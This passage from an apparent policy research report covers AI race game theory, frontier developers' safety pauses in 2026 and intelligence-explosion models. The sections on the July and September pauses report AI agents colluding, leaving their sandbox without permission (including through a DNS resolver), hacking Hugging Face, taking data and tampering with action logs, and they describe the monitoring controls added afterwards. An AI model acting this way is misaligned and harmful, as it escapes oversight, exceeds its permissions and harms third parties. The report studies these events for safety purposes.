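The result about knowledge changes when developers can keep adjusting their speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a full stop to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. The firms risk a disaster only while the more capable one is above the threshold. As a firm's capability grows, its own profits grow at rate α and its rival's shrink at rate β.

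Suppose the risk per unit of time above the threshold is a constant λ. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and can't sustain pacing, a joint pace that keeps to the threshold. If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable. If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable but permanent racing is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

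Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its internal models from the other until it deploys them. In part of the middle range, pacing now lasts only if the delay before deployment is short enough, because a long delay lets a firm that breaks the pace build a large lead before its rival can respond. In the 2013 model, teams choose once, so they can use information only to learn how close their rivals are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also use it to detect a rival speeding up. Real developers revise their plans all the time, so the newer result is the better guide to secrecy, although a leader that knows a rival is close may still cut its tests out of fear.

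### How much of the hurry is racing

Armstrong and colleagues leave out every reason for haste except rivals. A team alone in their model would always practise for the full 12 months, because waiting costs it nothing. Gan adds impatience, so the model can separate racing from other kinds of haste. A lab accepts another month's delay only if that month reduces the danger (strictly, the cumulative hazard of catastrophe) by at least

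Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, and κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning.

The baseline has three labs, r = 0.25%, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075. This value of κ means that a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Under these assumptions, a competing lab accepts a month of delay only if it reduces the danger by at least 8.25%. Impatience contributes 0.25 points of this threshold. Another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and the contest for the prize contributes the remaining 7.5. Labs under a common rule would accept any month of delay that reduced the danger by at least 0.25%.

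At these settings, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 55 months if arriving early no longer improved a lab's chance of the prize, and 69 months under a common rule. Racing in the strict sense therefore accounts for 37 of the 51 months lost relative to the common rule. The other 14 are lost because each lab ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. If the labs instead started by counting all of the danger, while still competing for the prize, they would take about 37 months by Gan's formula, and the contest would account for 32 of the 51 months.

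How much of the lost time racing explains depends on how dangerous a full-speed takeoff is. The baseline chance of catastrophe is 75%. At 25%, the same formula gives about 33 months without racing and 48 under a common rule, so racing explains only about half of the lost time. Below about 12%, impatience and disregard for the shared danger would be enough to make labs go this fast even without racing.

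None of this measures how strong competition actually is. Gan assumed that racing labs would put half of their compute into research and set κ to match. The model shows how strong competition would have to be for labs to hurry despite understanding that the danger was large. Labs that think the danger is small could be hurrying for other reasons.

In this model, more rivals shorten the takeoff, from about 28 months with two labs to 15 with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that extra firms shift a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed. With enough competitors, firms race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well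 try to win.

How much the winner would gain is also uncertain. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that whoever won the "race" for electricity or cars got rich, but the balance of power stayed much the same and every developed country now has both. It argues that being first would be decisive only in a fast takeoff. If a head start counted for half as much as in Gan's baseline, the 18 months would become 29.

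### When holding back is the best reply

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither rushed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing in this form and then disputes it, arguing that racing raises the risks and makes opponents more likely to race.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argued in March 2026 that the game may be less hostile than this. He imagines a country that puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and perhaps 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, the country should rush too, since that lowers the risk of extinction and gives it a chance of the future it prefers. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk by 40 percentage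 points, and winning may not be worth that.

Whether it is worth it depends on how much the two countries mind sharing the future. Enmity can measure this as well. Let a future under the country's own control be worth 1, one under its rival's control 1 − e, a shared future the midpoint of the two, and extinction 0. Suppose that if both rush, each has an even chance of being first. With e = ½, the country can expect:

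| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Each side's best reply is to do what the other does, whether that is holding back or rushing. This is a stag hunt, named after the story of hunters who can catch a stag only together and go after rabbits if they doubt each other. Restraint is stable here without enforcement. But if e rises above 8/9, a shared future is worth so little that rushing is better whatever the other does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

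Stability also requires trust. With e = ½, the country should hold back if it sees at least a 46% chance that its rival will too. With e = 0.8, the game is still a stag hunt, but the country needs to be 84% sure. Carlsmith warns that distrust can be self-fulfilling, because a country gives its rival a reason to defect by announcing that the rival will obviously do so. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people react this way. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A taste for risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices; participants' early choices, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also helped to explain them. The participants weren't running AI companies, but in the model, bitter rivals stop holding back if they see more than a 16% chance of defection,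 so it might take little fear to start a race.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how dangerous building AI must be for a mutual pause to be stable. If winning is worth W, losing control of AI does harm D, and nothing changes while both sides pause, then building alone is worse than pausing once the chance of losing control exceeds W/(W + D). A side that thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good should therefore prefer to pause at any risk above 10%, if the other side does too. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold. The post concludes that the hard part of an agreement is assuring each side that the other is keeping to it. RAND is less hopeful about the incentives, because its own model of the choice between speeding up and holding back suggests that they will continue to favour acceleration.

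The players' choices in all these games depend on how much danger they believe there is. Suppose the rival thinks the risk of extinction is 5% whatever anybody does. With e = ½, it expects 0.95 from rushing alone and about 0.71 from mutual restraint, so it rushes. The first country's best reply is then to rush too, even though it has judged the danger correctly. An enforceable treaty might not help, because the rival also expects about 0.71 if both rush. It therefore gains nothing by signing, and any loss from delay would make it refuse. Carlsmith considers this situation worse than either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, since one side doesn't even want everyone to slow down. Researchers might change the rival's mind by showing it alarming failures in weaker systems, but those are harder to find when both sides are rushing.

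## What developers' conduct shows about competitive pressure

Every frontier developer has rivals, so evidence about racing has to come from how companies behave under competition. Their conduct is most informative when it changes in response to a rival's actions, or when a company gives up something a rival could take. OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models in 2026, so it had at least some room to slow down.

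### The longest pause a leader could take alone

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models of any kind. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The estimate suggests that the leading company is at most about four months ahead of its nearest rival, because that rival can't be further behind than the developers of those models are. If another American company is closer, the lead is shorter. Unreleased models could make the actual lead longer or shorter, since the leader and its rivals may each have something better in-house.

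A four-month lead leaves little time for practice. In the earlier example of a 14-point band with four systems, a leader that stopped for an extra month with each system would use up its whole lead. The lead would run out sooner if rivals sped up. At 14 points a year, a four-month gap is about 4.7 points on Epoch's index. If the leader stopped and its rivals began to progress three times as fast, they would close that gap in about 40 days.

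A government that leads in AI may refuse to slow down because it wants to protect its lead. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot" and meant to stay ahead (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A large lead would make it easier to pause without falling behind, but Trump gave it as a reason not to pause. He would not have this reason if China had no AI industry, so it fits the definition of competitive pressure. But he also believes that fears about AI are overblown, and might have refused to slow down anyway.

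### Time for testing

Shorter testing would directly reduce the practice developers get. In April 2025 OpenAI faced criticism for shortening its safety tests and for releasing its GPT-4.1 model without the usual safety report, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*. The company was also relying more on automated evaluations to speed up product development, though it said it had not abandoned human-led tests.

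Automating tests can save days without losing anything if a program can run them just as well, but it helps less with failures that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to it, then used the failures to build new evaluations and improve alignment on long tasks. This was almost ideal practice at finding and fixing failures, and it happened at a company with close rivals. But it depended on letting people use the model for a while before release, a step that a company in a hurry could easily cut.

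Outside researchers have gained deeper access in some respects since 2025. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a 2026 pilot and found several new vulnerabilities, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work in a secure environment on its premises and talk to its employees.

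Complaints about rushed tests in 2025 and closer outside scrutiny in 2026 do not show a clear trend. Counting evaluators' days of access to each model would help, but as models work on their own for longer, evaluators need more days to learn the same amount about them. Suppose an evaluator has three weeks with each model and wants to watch it attempt a task five times, adjusting the test after each attempt. If each attempt takes an hour, the evaluator can finish in a day and try dozens of other tasks, but if each takes four days, the five attempts use up 20 of the 21 days. A developer that shortens its tests as tasks get longer therefore loses more information about its models than the cut in days suggests, whether or not rivals are the reason for the cut.

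### Safeguards that depend on a rival

Frontier developers publish policies that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that many of these policies include a promise to halt development if a worrying ability appears before suitable protections are ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main thresholds, High and Critical. The company does not release a model with a High level of capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release the model.

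In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced an exception for competition: if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) sets out the conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

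OpenAI's exception is unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure because it makes the company's standards depend on a rival's conduct. A company with no rivals could never use it. Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism at the time. But it is evidence only of what OpenAI might do, since it has no effect until someone invokes it.

The exception makes more sense for misuse than for misalignment. If a rival's model already gives weapon recipes to anyone who asks, a second company adds little protection by refusing. But a second misaligned system adds danger however careless the rival is, because it has its own aims and its own chances to escape control. So the requirement not to increase overall risk should rule out most cuts to alignment work, provided OpenAI assesses that risk honestly.

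The condition about staying more protective also limits how far standards could fall. If every developer adopted the same exception and followed it exactly, none could drop to the level of its least careful rival, so they could not keep lowering one another's standards indefinitely. But the others could still end up only slightly above the least careful developer, which could be one without any such rule.

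The framework was still in force in May 2026, when OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* described it as the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. In August the company said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), so the exception may not last. That summer OpenAI was tightening its requirements in response to problems with its own systems.

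### The July pause

In July 2026 OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal AI agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that they took private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut it down.

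OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and customers' products continued.

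A second concern arose on 7 August, when OpenAI decided that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. When the company announced the two-week pause on 18 August, the two weeks were over, but it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller experiments provided more evidence of alignment. Many other jobs were also on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

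During these weeks, OpenAI put stronger barriers around programs that run code written by models and cut more of them off from the internet. It also extended its monitoring, which had left out some training and testing. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

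Most of this is containment, which limits the damage a misaligned system can do, and only part of it concerns the system's goals. OpenAI also said it was moving safety and alignment jobs to the new systems first, which implies that the pause had interrupted some of the work it was meant to protect. A two-week pause in capability training can therefore provide much less than two weeks of practice.

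OpenAI did all this without a matching pause by its main rival, Anthropic. On 14 August Anthropic said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest run on hold anyway. Axios noted that both companies were still developing new models and expected to sell shares to the public. Pressure from investors or customers counts as racing only if they would leave for a rival.

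The delay to Astra was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold and would need stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI had launched it by 11 September.

### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent was working on an information-search task in an environment that should have had no internet access. It found that it could use a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that this was the first such escape OpenAI had disclosed since announcing its new controls 33 days earlier. He took it as a sign that those controls were not enough.

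OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and this time it stopped running them altogether while it strengthened its systems. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further for weaknesses. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its environments and resumed training with internet access blocked.

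The second round produced more demanding rules. Three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hoped these documents would eventually become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. By November, a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

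The two pauses show the value of practice and the danger of too little. A failure in July led to new controls, a failure in September exposed a hole in them, and OpenAI closed it while the damage was still limited. But the September escape suggests that the first repairs were incomplete when training resumed. It is harder to say whether rivals made OpenAI resume too early, because engineers with no competitors also miss things, and another month of checking might not have found the problem with the DNS resolver.

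### What the pauses cost

Anthropic later reported a delay of its own. It put off pretraining its next frontier model by six weeks and said that no safety incident had prompted this. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported both, citing TechCrunch. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

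The table compares these delays with a four-month lead, the longest consistent with Epoch's estimate for open-weight models. The comparison assumes that each company stopped all progress during its delay, although none did.

| Delay | Length | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July pause | 14 days | 11% |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 9% |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | 42 days | 34% |

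OpenAI's two pauses would have used up about a fifth of such a lead. The true share could be larger, because its lead over Anthropic, if it had one, was surely shorter than four months. It could also be smaller, because much of the company's research continued. Anthropic also lost less than its six weeks suggest, because a company can keep improving an existing model with further training while it waits to build the next one. Chan and colleagues mention this as a possible way around training runs that can last three months or more.

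The permanent safeguards may delay progress more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. If that applied to all of its research computing, and if, as Gan assumes, quadrupling research computing only doubled the pace of progress, a 12-month band would take about five weeks longer to cross. The two pauses lasted three and a half weeks in total. Five weeks is an upper estimate, since plenty of research computing needs no such monitoring. Still, a company under extreme pressure would probably resist an ongoing slowdown like this at least as hard as a brief pause.

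It is unclear whether rivals gained much. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it while calling for shared safety standards, and a cautious company's losses would strengthen the case for them. There is some evidence that the July pause did little commercial harm. In early September, so many people were using Astra that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company turning customers away for lack of computing power has probably not lost its market to a two-week delay. But OpenAI could have fallen behind in research without losing customers, and this evidence doesn't cover the September pause, which came later.

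OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its agents had attacked another company and acted without permission on government websites, and more incidents could have brought lawsuits or regulation. Its head of safety systems and several other senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. A pause that keeps researchers from leaving may help a company compete. The July and September pauses are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that a developer would give up a lead. Anthropic's delay is better evidence because it was longer and no incident prompted it, although the account of its motive comes from Anthropic itself.

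These delays show that competition leaves developers some slack, since a company that believed any lost week would be fatal would have kept training while it fixed its security. They do not show that developers have much slack, because none was long enough to make a rival likely to overtake, on the most generous estimate of the lead. A six-month delay to study a model properly, as in some of the earlier examples, would be a far harder test, and no developer has delayed for nearly that long.

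A pause may be short for reasons other than competition. OpenAI's conditions for resuming in September concerned repairs and further testing, and a company without rivals might have finished that work in the same 11 days. OpenAI's interest in joint action is stronger evidence of racing. On 11 September Siddiqui reported that at a staff meeting its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, and that agreement might be difficult. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, praised competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. They also argued for common safety standards, partly so that more cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage.

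Karnofsky's view that developers do not all secretly wish to slow down is a reason to treat calls for a joint pause carefully. A developer risks little by calling for one when rivals are unlikely to agree, and common standards can hamper its competitors. But if Altman means what he says, OpenAI would pause for longer alongside other developers than it has paused alone. The extra weeks would directly measure how much practice OpenAI is losing to competitive pressure.

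## How AI that does AI research could rush through capability levels

A developer with no rivals could still have too little time to study each system if its AI did the research that leads to the next one. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe how this could happen in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They use "software" to mean everything that improves AI apart from extra computing power, such as training algorithms, data, fine-tuning, and the prompts and tools around a model.

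### One trip round the loop

Suppose a company trains an AI that can do everything its human researchers do. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained this AI can then run a huge number of copies. The company sets the copies to work on better software. Each improvement lets the company run more copies, or faster and more capable ones, without buying new chips, and these copies then look for the next improvement.

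Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could support an AI workforce equivalent to 2 million to 200 million human researchers, whereas frontier companies employ thousands. The company can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and the range allows for uncertainty.

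The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such AI might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until better software made the AI more efficient.

AI could also improve its own hardware, by designing better chips or by running the robots and factories that make them. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate the chance that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself if people did nothing to slow it down. Their estimates are about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The software loop is the least likely to sustain acceleration but by far the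 fastest, because a company can use better software almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. A software loop could carry AI through several levels of capability before a new chip factory opened.

### When progress accelerates

A feedback loop doesn't guarantee acceleration, because improvements get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, software efficiency has doubled and the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

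Now suppose each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, so successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers. These doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. Because the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, and slows down if it grows by more.

A standard equation from the economics of growth expresses the same idea:

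dA/dt = δ L^a A^(1−b)

Here A is the level of software, L is the labour that goes into improving it, and δ is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra labour helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, δL^a/A^b. If labour grows at a steady percentage rate, software growth can hold steady only if A^b grows as fast as L^a, so software doubles a/b times whenever labour doubles once. Cumulative research effort doubles as often as labour does in this case. The ratio a/b is therefore the returns to research, r: the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. (It has nothing to do with the discount rate in Gan's formula, which uses the same letter.)

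If AI does all the research, labour depends on software. With a stock of compute K, L = KA, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ K^a A^(1+a−b),

and a growth rate of δ K^a A^(a−b). When K is fixed, this rate rises with A only if a is larger than b, which is to say if r is above 1. At exactly 1, software grows at a constant rate, and below 1 its growth slows.

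In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses r for the whole exponent 1 + a − b, which this report calls p. This report's r and p pass 1 at the same point but otherwise differ, so confusing them would make acceleration look faster or slower than it is.

Suppose a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, so that r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, so the next doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, ten doublings take about 35 months instead of 60 at a constant growth rate. The table compares this with other values.

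| a | b | r | p | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 6 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 6 months | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 6 months | 21 months | 121 months |

The top two rows have the same r but different speeds. r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between a and b determines how sharply. In the top row, the first five doublings take 23 months and the last five take less than 12.

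Ord points out that if A measures only efficiency, the equation describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. After ten doublings of software, the company would have about a thousand times as many copies of an equally capable AI. That could be dangerous in itself, but it wouldn't carry AI through a capability band. Eth and Davidson therefore also count gains in capability, treating a gain as one doubling if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies would. They expect companies to convert much of their efficiency into capability, because developers have generally preferred a smarter model at the same cost to the same model at a lower cost.

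### How many years could fit into one

Davidson and Tom Houlden turned the equation into a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation starts when a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The stock of chips stays the same from then on. They drew the main inputs at random, many times over, from these ranges:

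| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room left for improvement, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Benefit of extra parallel labour (a) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour because researchers duplicate work and share the same chips for experiments. The estimate of how much software can improve is largely guesswork, based on how much more efficiently people learn than AI does and how far human learning might be from the best possible. In the simulation, r falls steadily as the remaining room for improvement shrinks, so any acceleration eventually ends.

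Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress. For the same amounts of progress within four months, the chances are about 40% and 10%. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

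The three-year result doesn't require acceleration if the initial speed-up is large enough. The estimate assumes that software has recently supplied half of AI progress and extra compute the other half. With compute fixed, three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software improvements. An eightfold speed-up held steady for a year would provide eight years' worth, or four years of overall progress. With the middle values of a and r, each doubling is at first only about 3% shorter than the last. Ten years of progress in one would require software to improve at 20 times its recent pace on average, which would take an unusually large initial jump, strong acceleration or some of both.

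If r were 0.6 and the other inputs had their middle values, progress would slow sharply, and the first year would bring about 12 doublings of software, or roughly a year and a half of overall progress. So researchers could lose a lot of practice with weaker systems even if r is somewhat below 1, provided the initial speed-up is large, but they would lose much less if progress then slowed quickly.

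In a variant where AI's contribution builds up gradually over five years, the forecast chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to about 32%. Davidson and Houlden think this is probably because the variant begins with a higher r and with software further from its limits.

All of these results assume that nobody pauses to help people understand what is happening, make the AI safe or check for legal risks. The simulation therefore shows how fast progress could be if the developer made no time for practice. Stopping for a month with each new system would slow progress.

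### Why the loop cannot run to infinity

In the top row of the first table, the doublings get shorter so quickly that the equation gives infinitely many of them within about 46 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. He argues that the equation goes wrong partly because it treats the loop as continuous, as if each tiny improvement immediately began to help with research. But somebody has to design a better system, train it and put it to work before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the loop's generation time.

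Suppose the generation time can never fall below a month. At most twelve generations then fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, so the software level can't reach infinity in finite time. It can still grow very fast. If it starts at 1 and each monthly generation adds the square of the current level, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million in five months.

To reach infinity in finite time, the loop would have to shorten quickly enough that infinitely many generations took a finite total time. Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 2. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, so their total grows without limit. Ord proves that the loop reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the generation times have a finite total and software has no upper limit. The gain from each generation can even shrink, as long as the total gain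 has no limit.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by adding a fixed delay to the continuous equation. Any delay, however short, prevents software from reaching infinity. But when r is above 1, the total number of doublings eventually grows by a factor of about r during each delay. With r at 1.5 and a delay of three months, software that had doubled 40 times would have doubled about 60 times in total three months later.

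Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are very short. For example, an AI might take seconds to rewrite the instructions and tools it uses. But this improves only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and the gains would probably soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Improving the main training process takes months, and inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

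In the course Ord considers more likely, automation shortens the generation time, so growth speeds up until the loop can't get any shorter. Growth then continues at a steady but much higher rate and levels off as AI approaches some limit. This makes infinite growth less likely but doesn't make the loop safe. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year. At that rate, AI would cross the 14-point band from the earlier example in about five weeks instead of a year.

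### Long generations and short ones

Generation time, the time an AI takes to produce its successor, affects how many weaker systems developers can practice on. Suppose one company's AI takes six months to produce a successor with software 64 times better, while another company's AI produces a successor with software twice as good every month. After six months, both companies' software has improved by the same amount. The usual measure, doubling time, is one month for both, but the second company has built six new systems and the first only one.

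Their researchers would face the same trade-off as in the 14-point band, between how long they have with each system and how far its lessons must generalize. If generations are long, they have six months with one system, but the next is six doublings ahead. If generations are short, they have six systems only one doubling apart, with just a month to study each.

Generations may also get shorter over time. Suppose each doubling in the top row of the first table is one generation. The first six generations each last at least three months, and the other four are shorter. If researchers need three months to study a system properly, they can finish studying each of the first six before its successor arrives, but not any of the last four, which most resemble the dangerous system.

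Ord argues that AI-driven research would allow larger jumps in capability from one released model to the next, and so remove any chance society has to learn from the ill effects of "intermediately powerful AIs". The developer's own researchers could still study any systems trained between releases.

Ord suggests that governments might require frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training, because these times strongly affect how an intelligence explosion would unfold. The figures would also show roughly how much time there is to study each system before a stronger one exists.

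### Diminishing returns

Chan and colleagues list several frictions that could slow the loop or stop it from accelerating. The equation already accounts for diminishing returns through b. The proposed way to overcome them is a growing AI workforce. If it doubles each time software doubles, it can keep up as ideas get harder to find, as long as r stays above 1. Estimates of r from past AI research are uncertain, and most have ranges that include values below 1.

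Adding researchers may also speed up progress less than the equation implies. Economists have tested it mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, and some research problems have to be solved in order, however many researchers are available.

Diminishing returns could end the acceleration and still leave little time for practice. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and software first doubles in one month. Each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. This would happen after AI could already do all of AI research.

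### Compute for experiments

Researchers need chips to test new algorithms. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, holding compute fixed halves the exponent on labour in the equation. In the worked case, a falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while b stays at 0.4, so r drops from 1.5 to 0.75. Ten doublings then take about 84 months instead of 35, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that the loop would die out if labour and compute were strong complements, meaning that plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. A million AI researchers waiting for the same experiment to finish would not get the result any sooner than a thousand.

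Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the shortage of compute. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so developers can run more of them on the same chips. Developers can also run small experiments and extrapolate to large systems, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. With so much labour available, AIs could also check every experiment for bugs before it ran, and stop it as soon as it had produced the important result.

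These remedies work only if small experiments are informative enough. Efficiency gains reduce the compute each test needs, but they also make the frontier model more powerful, so if tests have to keep pace with the frontier, the company can't run more of them than before. Some algorithms also show their advantage only in very large training runs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r, which could very plausibly block the explosion. Researchers still disagree about how serious the shortage of compute would be.

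In the same article, Forethought is less worried about data. It expects progress to get harder once AI passes human level, because AI can no longer learn from people who are better than it is. AI will also invent techniques that no human has written about, and today's models learn a technique well only after seeing very many examples. But Forethought argues that these problems would slow each step by about the same proportion, so progress could still accelerate. If every doubling in the worked case took 50% longer, the ten doublings would take 52 months instead of 35. Researchers would have 50% more time with each system, but they would still have the least time with the last ones.

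### Tasks that AI cannot do

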